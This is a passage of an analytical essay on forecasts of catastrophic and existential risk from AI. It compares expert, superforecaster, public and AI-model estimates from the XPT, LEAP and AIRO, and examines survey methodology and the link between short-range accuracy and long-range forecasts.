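The two groups agreed on much about the future of AI. The median expert expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the median superforecaster expected one in 2060. Experts thought an AI would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, while superforecasters thought this would happen by 2050. FRI also compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found little difference between their short-term forecasts.

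AI specialists and superforecasters differed far more about the consequences. The specialists gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. In the written debates, the worried participants expected rapid progress to continue, doubted that developers could make AI systems act on human values, and thought people would use powerful systems anyway. The others expected regulation or a data shortage to slow progress and people to avoid systems that looked dangerous.

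FRI tried to separate disagreement about whether advanced AI will arrive from disagreement about what it will do. In a survey after the tournament, it asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in every area, would exist by 2070. Their median probability of AI-caused extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, which in ratio terms closes a little under half of the gap with the AI specialists' 3%. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, independently guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from differing views of how powerful it would become. But the comparison with the specialists overstates how much of the disagreement was about arrival, because their 3% was not conditional on AGI and would presumably have been higher if it had been.

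Part of the disagreement may have little to do with AI. People who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Karger suggests they hold a general belief about how fragile the world is. That belief could be a bias, with some people overestimating every risk and others underestimating them. It could also reflect real connections between the risks, since a forecaster who expects AI to help people make bioweapons should raise both estimates. The tournament's results can't show which explanation is right.

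### Why so few minds changed

Forecasts of AI-caused extinction changed the most. Between the first, private forecasts and the final ones, the AI specialists' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap between the two medians shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the specialists' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

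Both medians fell, so the superforecasters moved slightly away from the specialists, and all of the convergence came from the specialists. Karger is not sure that persuasion caused it. He says news during those months might have reassured the specialists, because more people had begun to pay attention to AI safety. The change is statistically significant by the usual test, but that test assumes the forecasts are independent, and the forecasters had spent months reading each other's arguments.

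Drop-out could also explain some of the apparent movement in the experts' median, if the early median included people who later left. About half of the experts left before the end. For example, five experts who start at 1%, 2%, 6%, 10% and 20% have a median of 6%. If the two most worried leave and nobody else changes their mind, the median falls to 2%.

Karger followed the discussions as they happened. In some, an expert cited Ord's estimates, a superforecaster replied that these were one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and the discussion stalled. In others, one person pointed out a fact that the other had missed, and the other revised a forecast. McCluskey's main success was with a participant who found it a mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. He recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the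 participant began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that this person had similar doubts that never came up.

FRI's 2023 report, which runs to about 800 pages, discussed several possible causes of the stalemate. The 18-page peer-reviewed version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), gives more weight to one of them. It says the result would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents, meaning people who revise their probabilities in proportion to the evidence. A Bayesian treats the sincere opinion of an informed stranger as evidence. A superforecaster who estimates 0.4% should therefore normally raise that estimate somewhat after meeting a group of specialists who estimate 3%, and the specialists should lower theirs somewhat, unless each side thinks the other's opinion has almost no value as evidence.

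The researchers find the result less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, and did so more freely when the outcome couldn't embarrass them for decades. In support, they report that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. These believers also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

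This evidence fits their explanation, but also others. An unbiased forecaster who believes that AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses human abilities will also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. It is harder to explain this way why the worried forecasters overestimated how much others shared their worries, which looks more like a real error. Both findings are about the worried forecasters, so they don't show how much the sceptics were also seeking confirmation.

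Participants often blamed the format for how little their views changed. They wrote comments on a website, at different times, to people they knew only by username. One wanted to set up calls to examine the disagreements properly, and another suspected that putting people in teams with strong identities had made them stubborn. Karger agrees that he would structure the debates more next time. But better conditions may not be enough. When the Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI and had them work only on that subject, neither side changed its views much.

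### Complaints about how FRI ran it

Astral Codex Ten quotes McCluskey as saying that he thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met, and that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He wrote that many superforecasters took recent progress in AI for the same sort of hype that had led to disappointment before. He concedes that he dealt with only a small fraction of the 169 participants. A sceptical participant complained instead that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning.

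These accounts don't show how much the whole group knew, but they make it doubtful that every "AI expert" had built or studied the systems in question. FRI also held the tournament just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which changed many people's views of AI. In May 2023, FRI asked a few of the forecasters whether they wanted to revise their answers, and they mostly did not.

Low engagement is a more serious problem for the claim that argument failed to persuade. McCluskey counted 59 questions. The organisers asked him to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged him to cover more, but he would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Another participant, commenting on FRI's announcement, recalled that a single pandemic forecast had taken about 90 minutes and that feedback from teammates often arrived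 more than a week later, when he had forgotten his own reasoning.

Karger accepts part of this. He says some of the conversations he read were excellent, while others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. He now thinks FRI should have asked fewer questions. But he points out that critics can say of any study that people should have thought for longer, and he believes this one got more engagement from experts and superforecasters than any earlier study of these risks. Even if he is right, the XPT may still be a poor test of whether a careful argument can change someone's mind about extinction.

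Only 19% of superforecasters dropped out, compared with 51% of experts. Karger calls this a big problem for measuring how beliefs changed but is not too worried about the final forecasts. He argues that the people who stayed hardly changed their forecasts, and that those who left probably wouldn't have either. But the experts who left may have held different views from the start, which would skew the final median even if nobody changed their mind. For a later study of nuclear risk, FRI decided to survey about 100 experts instead of asking them to debate online for four months.

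The Unjournal, which arranges open evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the 2023 report in 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* in July and a second in August. It later had the AI model Claude compare the report with the journal article, and presented the comparison as open to correction. According to the comparison, some of the revisions may have responded to the evaluators, but FRI had not adopted several larger suggestions, including a request for more statistical analysis. That request seems reasonable, because a median for nuclear specialists in the tournament is based on about ten people.

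A more basic objection is that even a perfectly run tournament might not give reliable forecasts. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the XPT as the most rigorous attempt to combine people's forecasts of existential risk, but gives reasons not to trust the result, including that short-range skill may not carry over to distant events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on the 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

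It is also unclear whom the two groups represent. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many in that movement regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity, so this could have raised the experts' estimates. It can't easily explain all of them, since the nuclear specialists' 0.55% estimate for extinction was more than five times the estimate for nuclear existential risk by Ord, one of the movement's founders. Another commenter on FRI's announcement suggested that an expert who spends months debating existential risk with strangers is probably unusually open to strange ideas, whereas forecasting tournaments are a normal activity for superforecasters.

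Karger describes the experts as a convenience sample, meaning people who were available and willing, and says they were probably younger than most people's idea of an expert. He would have preferred to start from a defined list, as the research group AI Impacts does when it surveys authors of computer science papers. But he does not assume that selection made the experts too worried. The most worried specialists may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend about 50 hours forecasting them, and the experts' answers were close to those in earlier surveys. Selection could have affected the superforecasters too. Three of them turned down Karger's invitation because they thought the experts were wrong about these dangers and had better things to do themselves. If many others stayed away for the same reason, then superforecasters in general would put the risk of extinction below 1%.

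## How much does the answer depend on who is asked and how?

In the XPT, two groups answered the same questions in the same months, so the difference between their answers came from differences between the groups. Most other published forecasts are harder to compare because different groups answered different questions on different dates.

The main survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is now the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about catastrophes, according to FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In September 2026 FRI opened the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts made by AI models. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives AIRO's first figures alongside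 those of the LEAP experts. The table adds two forecasts from Metaculus and one from a survey of people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least about 10% of the world's people.

| Who | When | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | Catastrophe caused by AI | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
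| AIRO (four AI models) | 10 September 2026 | Catastrophe caused by AI | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | Catastrophe, any cause | – | 4.2% | 10% |
| AIRO (four AI models) | 10 September 2026 | Catastrophe, any cause | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Metaculus users | Running forecast | World population falls by 10% or more within five years | – | – | 33% |
| Metaculus users | January 2025 | Human extinction, any cause | – | – | 1% |
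| 59 Summit attendees | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | – | – | 25% |

The LEAP and AIRO rows are comparable because FRI asked both groups nearly the same questions within four months. The AI models' probability for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was three times the experts'. Subtracting the AI rows from the any-cause rows puts the risk from all other dangers by 2050 at roughly 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts, though medians don't subtract exactly. The two groups' forecasts therefore differ on AI but hardly at all on nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers.

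Metaculus's population question is close enough to compare with the any-cause rows. Its threshold is slightly harder to reach because births would offset some of the deaths, yet Metaculus users gave 33% and the LEAP experts gave 10%. Nothing else in the table is comparable with the 1% for extinction or with the Summit's 25%. Permanent disempowerment includes futures in which everyone survives but humans no longer control what happens to them. One Summit respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

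Surveys also define "catastrophe" differently. In June 2026 MIT FutureTech, a research group, published a study in which 272 experts judged 18 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. These estimates are far above the LEAP experts' 0.3%, but the MIT panel's definition of a catastrophe started at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

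LEAP had a question closer to that one, about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15% by 2031. The MIT panel still seems more worried overall, because its figures apply to each risk separately, but much of the apparent contradiction comes from the difference in definitions.

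### Who answers

The Summit's organisers warned that people who work on existential risk have mostly already decided that it deserves attention. Respondents' answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a mean of 34%. A critic added that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared a set of ideas, recommended memos to them by prominent people in that circle, and then polled them. One organiser replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the memos, which may be true but doesn't address how the guests were chosen.

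Selection can greatly change a median even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose one in five AI researchers puts the risk at 30% and the rest put it at 1%. The median is then 1%. But if those who say 30% are five times as likely as the rest to attend a conference on existential risk, they make up five-ninths of the researchers there, and the median at the conference is 30%.

LEAP chose its experts by professional standing, and they include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. In the first three waves, FRI made 408 pairwise comparisons of these professions' forecasts of AI progress and found statistically significant differences in 32, when chance alone would produce about 20. Economists and technical staff at AI companies, for example, therefore gave similar forecasts on average. But the comparisons covered only AI progress, and people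 who agree about progress can still disagree about catastrophe, as many did in the XPT.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) chose the 22 participants in its follow-up to the XPT because they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried participants gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance and the sceptics gave it 0.12%. With views that far apart, the median of the whole group would depend almost entirely on how many of each kind FRI invited. The ratio between the two sides' forecasts also depended on the event, falling from about 170 to 32 when FRI asked the same participants about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median forecasts for that event were 32% among the worried participants and 1% among the sceptics.

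A survey can select people without regard to their interest in the subject. In late 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. High estimates are therefore common well outside the Summit's circle. Researchers who worry about AI may still be more likely to respond, and this kind of sampling can't prevent that.

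### Slow and rapid progress

Like FRI's survey after the XPT, LEAP is designed to separate disagreement about how far AI will advance from disagreement about what it will then do. Participants estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe under different scenarios for its capabilities in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

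| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| With no scenario specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve. AI's share of all catastrophic risk also changes. FRI calculated it for each participant, and the median among experts was about 30% in the slow scenario and 67% in the rapid one.

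Optimists and pessimists gave similar reasons for the increase, saying that faster progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would occur and frighten governments into action before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

These figures don't mean that speeding up AI would multiply the risk by five. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) gives the example of forecasters who expect a weak economy if the Democrats win an election. They may think the Democrats would harm the economy, or that voters will choose the Democrats because the economy is already weak. Similarly, a world with rapid AI progress by 2030 is probably one in which companies raced each other and governments did little to restrain them, and both could raise the risk on their own. FRI claims only that the scenarios partly identify the extra risk from rapid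 progress.

The slow scenario also includes considerable progress. In the version from LEAP's first wave, AI does about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots load dishwashers in some homes. If the ninth wave's short description refers to a similar scenario, the 2% is a forecast for a world in which AI keeps advancing.

To get one overall probability, a forecaster has to weight the forecast for each scenario, including a moderate one between the two, by the chance of that scenario. LEAP's first wave seemed to supply those weights.

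### A share of votes is not a probability

When FRI published the first three waves in November 2025, it reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the experts had not been asked for these probabilities. FRI had asked them what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress made. The 23% was therefore a predicted share of votes, which can differ greatly from a probability, just as a candidate expected to get 55% of the votes in an election may have a 90% chance of winning.

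Let *r* be a forecaster's probability that progress will be rapid. She expects a share *a* of the panel to vote "rapid" if it is, and a share *b* to vote "rapid" if it isn't. The share she should expect is

$$ra + (1-r)b.$$

If the panel judges perfectly, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, and this equals *r*. Otherwise the two are equal only by coincidence. Suppose Ada and Ben, the invented forecasters from earlier, are both on the panel.

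| | Chance of rapid progress | Vote for "rapid" if it happens | Vote for "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10% | 50% | 20% | 23% |
| Ben | 30% | 65% | 5% | 23% |

They give the same answer, although Ben thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as Ada does.

The blogger titotal took up the criticism and added that the best answer depends on how FRI scores it. FRI used squared error, which rewards people for reporting the average share they expect. If it had used the absolute difference between forecast and result, the best answer would have been the median share, 20% for Ada and 5% for Ben. Titotal doubted that people would work this out during a long survey, after reading three and a half pages of scenario descriptions. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted to misreading the question.

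Bouchard used a volcano to illustrate why the question is odd. If someone asks what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland has erupted since 2025, the answer will be close to 0% or 100%. This example supports FRI more than Bouchard suggests, because when everyone will agree on the outcome, the expected share equals the probability, and squared-error scoring rewards people for reporting it. LEAP's question fails as a measure of probability because people will probably still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed.

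That disagreement was also why FRI asked about votes. No measurement will show which scenario came about, but FRI can count votes, score the forecasts against them and reward accuracy. Connacher Murphy, a LEAP author, defended this approach in a reply to Bouchard but agreed that the report had omitted the important qualification that respondents were choosing the best match of three scenarios. Ezra Karger argued that asking experts about their peers usefully separates the panel's view from that of a stubborn individual who will call progress rapid whatever happens.

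In December 2025 FRI changed the report and its announcement to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The wording is now accurate, but nobody can recover the missing probabilities from the answers. The 23% and 28% therefore can't serve as weights for the catastrophe forecasts. Karger pointed out that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, which is fair, since it concerned one question out of 18.

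A later wave handled a similar difficulty better. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a question about whether more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Respondents now give a probability, and FRI can still settle the question by counting votes. However, the probability that a majority will agree AGI exists may differ from the probability that it does exist.

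### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The LEAP error may have shifted a figure by some percentage points. In FRI's survey of the public for its 2023 report on the XPT, asking the question differently shifted the answer by a factor of 750,000. When asked for a percentage, the median respondent gave human extinction by 2100 a 5% chance, close to the XPT experts' 6%.

In a follow-up with the same sample, FRI showed people ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). FRI then asked them to give the chance of extinction as "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million.

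The second answer is hardly credible as the public's real belief either, even though respondents had more help with it. The public's estimate for all causes combined is 600 times lower than the XPT's 0.004% for asteroids and other non-human causes alone. It also implies that the end of humanity is 50 times less likely than one person's death by lightning. Most respondents had probably never thought about the number before and based their answers on how the question was presented.

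FRI had changed both the format and the examples at once. Readers of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about which mattered more. One expected the many examples of tiny probabilities to have the larger effect. Another expected odds to produce low answers even with few examples, because people hear odds mainly for things like lotteries and percentages mostly for events with probabilities between 5% and 95%. Asking some people for odds without examples, and others for percentages with them, would show how much each change contributed.

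The available answers can matter too. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a 2015 survey by Randle and Eckersley in which the lowest option was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance". Anyone who believed the chance was 1 in 10,000 could not say so. Greenberg's surveys offered 18 options, six of them below 1%. Two of these surveys used identical wording and each polled more than 200 people from the same online marketplace for small tasks, but their medians were 1% and 0.00001%, which differ by a factor of 100,000.

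The public's estimates of extinction risk are close to worthless as measures of that risk. In earlier work by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Americans' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. That median is three times the figure FRI's sample gave for extinction from all causes. But in LEAP's ninth wave, the public gave a smaller disaster, an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, a 35% chance by 2050, while experts gave it 62%. The samples and deadlines differ, but it would be strange for the public to expect fewer AI accidents than experts do and still think extinction more likely.

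It matters much more whether experts are as sensitive to the format. One reader of the XPT announcement wondered whether the median AI expert's estimate of around 2% might have been 1 in 50,000 on a different form. FRI had not tried the odds format on its experts. Their answers give some reassurance. The median was 0.55% for extinction from nuclear war in the XPT and 0.08% for a catastrophe by 2030 in LEAP's slow scenario, so many experts were making distinctions below 1%. Their estimates could still all be too high or too low.

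Experts do respond to wording on other questions. Bouchard cites an AI Impacts survey in which the median date for AGI moved by 69 years when the question referred to "occupations" instead of "tasks". Murphy replied that someone could reasonably consider the two different. He also thinks the 750,000-fold shift reflects a problem with measuring low probabilities, which he distinguishes from ordinary phrasing effects. In November 2025 he said that FRI was testing both question framing and how LEAP collects answers, and would publish the results.

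Until those results appear, readers can partly check forecasts against the rules of probability. A forecast for extinction from all causes must be at least as high as the forecast for any one cause, and extinction can't be more likely than a catastrophe defined to include it. A forecaster who sees her own answers side by side can correct such mistakes, but her forecasts could follow every rule of this kind and still all be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

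### AI models as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) replaces the human panel with AI models. Each week, the models search the web and submit probabilities with a short explanation and their main sources. Because fatigue doesn't limit the models, the institute can ask them about many more events and dates than it could ask a person.

FRI picks the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks, and allows only one from each model family. At launch, these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The headline forecast is the unweighted median of their four forecasts, which is the average of the middle two.

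The four models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. That median is the average of the middle two forecasts, and neither exceeds 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Three models were therefore fairly close together, and Opus 5 was far below them. If FRI replaced any of those three with another model that answered 1.5%, the median would fall to between 3% and 4.5%, even though the actual risk had not changed.

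Harford (2026) reported in *The problem with P(doom)* that the figure had dropped below 5% by 23 September, less than two weeks after the launch. News, a change of model or ordinary variation between runs could each explain a drop of that size. The four models may also share errors, because two companies built them all and each model can access the same web pages, including FRI's accounts of what human experts believe.

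AIRO's forecasts also imply that the average annual risk of an AI catastrophe is highest from 2031 to 2050. The models gave a catastrophe a 0.01% chance within 12 months and a 0.47% chance by the end of 2030, which implies a hazard rate of about 0.14% a year after the first year. The rate rises to about 0.29% a year from 2031 to 2050, then falls back to about 0.14% in the second half of the century.

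The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) takes the models seriously mainly because of their performance on ForecastBench, its benchmark for comparing AI forecasters with superforecasters. In July 2026 FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work and so has a stake in the answer, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The human scores also came from individuals who worked mostly alone and barely updated their forecasts.

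Live tournaments partly answer that objection, since people and machines forecast the same events at the same time. They also rule out leakage, in which a model picks up the answer to a question about the past. An earlier review, *AI forecasting in 2026*, had found that claims of parity did not rule this out. Two AI models took the top places in the Metaculus Cup in early September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches but no longer thinks anyone can dismiss the machines. On short questions about politics and current events, the best AI systems now seem roughly as good as the best people.

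Catastrophe questions differ from those on ForecastBench, some of which come from prediction markets. Forecasters see the market's price on these before they answer. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the results for 527 forecasters, human and AI, up to 11 August. None had beaten the market price by enough to rule out luck after correcting for the number of tests, and 442 had done worse than the price. A system could score very well by copying the price, but it would have no comparable price to copy for a catastrophe in 2050. The ForecastBench questions that have resolved so far are also mostly those with the shortest deadlines, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out.

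AIRO also has its models forecast risk on the assumption that AI advances faster than they predict. Their average forecast was that the top score on the Epoch index would reach 176 by March 2027. When each model instead had to assume a score that it gave only a 25% chance of being exceeded, its forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose, typically by a factor of 1.42. About a year earlier, FRI had found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions like this one than on ordinary ones. Researchers there told Alexander that the models had probably improved since but were still behind top superforecasters. He adds that the best human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, on which AIRO's risk figures depend.

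Forecasters who are equally accurate on short questions have given very different forecasts of catastrophe. AIRO's 12.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is six times the median that superforecasters gave in the XPT. Four years of news might explain that difference, but not the fivefold difference between Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which answered on the same day and could search the same web.

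## Does short-range accuracy show whose long-range forecast to trust?

When two groups disagree about something nobody can check until 2100, their accuracy can still be compared on events that have already happened. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the XPT partly to make that comparison. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, which the institute published that September, reports almost no connection between people's accuracy on those questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

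### Two simple rules that people failed to beat

The 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread), a gap that could easily be due to chance. An earlier review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, found few studies that compared experts with skilled generalists. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well.

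A sample of educated members of the public was less accurate than the participants, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly the 3rd percentile. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one that always forecasts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

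This is a problem for choosing long-range forecasters by their short-range scores. The no-change rule would give human extinction a probability of zero every year, so it would fail to predict extinction if it happened. The rule scores well as long as nothing dramatic happens, and a forecaster who assumes nothing dramatic will happen can match its score.

Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between groups. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation. Taking the median can't remove an error that most participants share, and most of them made the same error on AI.

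### Too slow on AI, too fast on hydrogen

The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what AI systems actually achieved. The first three rows are benchmarks, standard tests for comparing AI models.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
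| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but in every row the experts gave the actual outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results are far from independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, and that one surprise could account for all four, in which case the evidence favours the experts by only about 2 or 4 to 1. If the results were independent, the Bayes factor would be about 65, far above the 20-to-1 standard used earlier for survival.

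By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times that amount (0.32 million tonnes) and experts 60 times (0.60 million).

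Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both fields. This made them less accurate than the experts on AI and more accurate on climate technology, and the two groups scored about the same over all 38 questions. Someone who cares about AI therefore has some reason to rely on the experts' AI record rather than the overall result, though that record consists of a few closely related questions.

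### How strong a link could the test have missed?

To see whether more accurate forecasters viewed existential risk differently, FRI divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their forecasts for 2100. It also calculated the correlations between accuracy and forecasts of long-run risks. On a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no straight-line relationship, all the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

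A weak relationship could still exist. The correlation is across people, so its precision depends first on how many of them there were. If all 169 participants count, the smallest correlation that the test had an 80% chance of detecting is about

$$r_{\min} \approx \frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\sqrt{169-3}} \approx 0.22,$$

where 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

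The number of questions matters because a score on 38 questions is partly luck. Luck is unrelated to what people believe about extinction, so it weakens any observed correlation between skill and those beliefs. If a share *s* of the variation in scores reflects skill, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by √*s*. The smallest true correlation that researchers could reliably detect is therefore 0.22/√*s*.

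| Share of the variation in scores due to skill | Smallest true correlation with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.31 |
| 20% | 0.49 |

Nobody knows which row applies. If separating skill from luck takes about 100 questions, as the estimate quoted earlier suggests, the top row is probably too generous. Several questions were also closely related, and many participants answered only part of the set. If skill accounted for half the variation, a true correlation of 0.2 would more likely than not have gone undetected.

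FRI's result is therefore good evidence against a strong relationship. If accurate forecasters were nearly all sceptics, or nearly all worried, the analysis should have shown it. The result can't rule out a modest tendency in either direction, but such a tendency would be too weak to show whether 6% or 1% is the better forecast for extinction.

### Later surprises

The participants made their forecasts just before ChatGPT appeared, which might explain why they underestimated AI progress. But people who forecast much later, knowing how quickly AI had begun to improve, also underestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) lists examples, including several of his own forecasts.

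Todd joined FRI's LEAP panel in August 2025. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but the top score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He also expected AI to score 23% on a programming benchmark by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year before then. Revenue forecasts were too low as well. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic together would be bringing in revenue at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July.

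Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged the shape of benchmark curves. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated the rise from 2% to 4% more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

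The most striking miss concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem of that kind in about 2054. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year.

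On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal AI system had produced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is whether smooth fluid motion can break down. According to OpenAI's proof, it can, in finite time. The company published a written proof and a version in Lean, a computer language in which software can check each logical step.

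Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) accepted the claim in its headline but noted that the result was controversial. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reported that independent mathematicians still needed to examine the proof. As of 24 October, Todd said the result had not yet been formally validated and thought validation could take several years. The Lean version makes a gap in the logic unlikely, but people still have to confirm that it proves the statement the Clay Institute asked about. The forecasters were probably badly wrong, but a question that required official recognition by the end of 2026 could still resolve "no", which would make their 5% forecast look reasonable.

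Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field in which techniques that work well elsewhere seem to fail, though he says that some experts don't see a problem. Those experts have a case, because some events that well-calibrated forecasters give a 5% chance will happen, and a list of surprises leaves out the unlikely events that didn't happen. Todd himself points out that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

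Some forecasts also overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put measurable progress at roughly 65% of the pace in their own scenario, and later at about 75%. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, credited 352 AI scientists surveyed in 2016 with predicting the AI revolution, so it was possible to foresee rapid progress.

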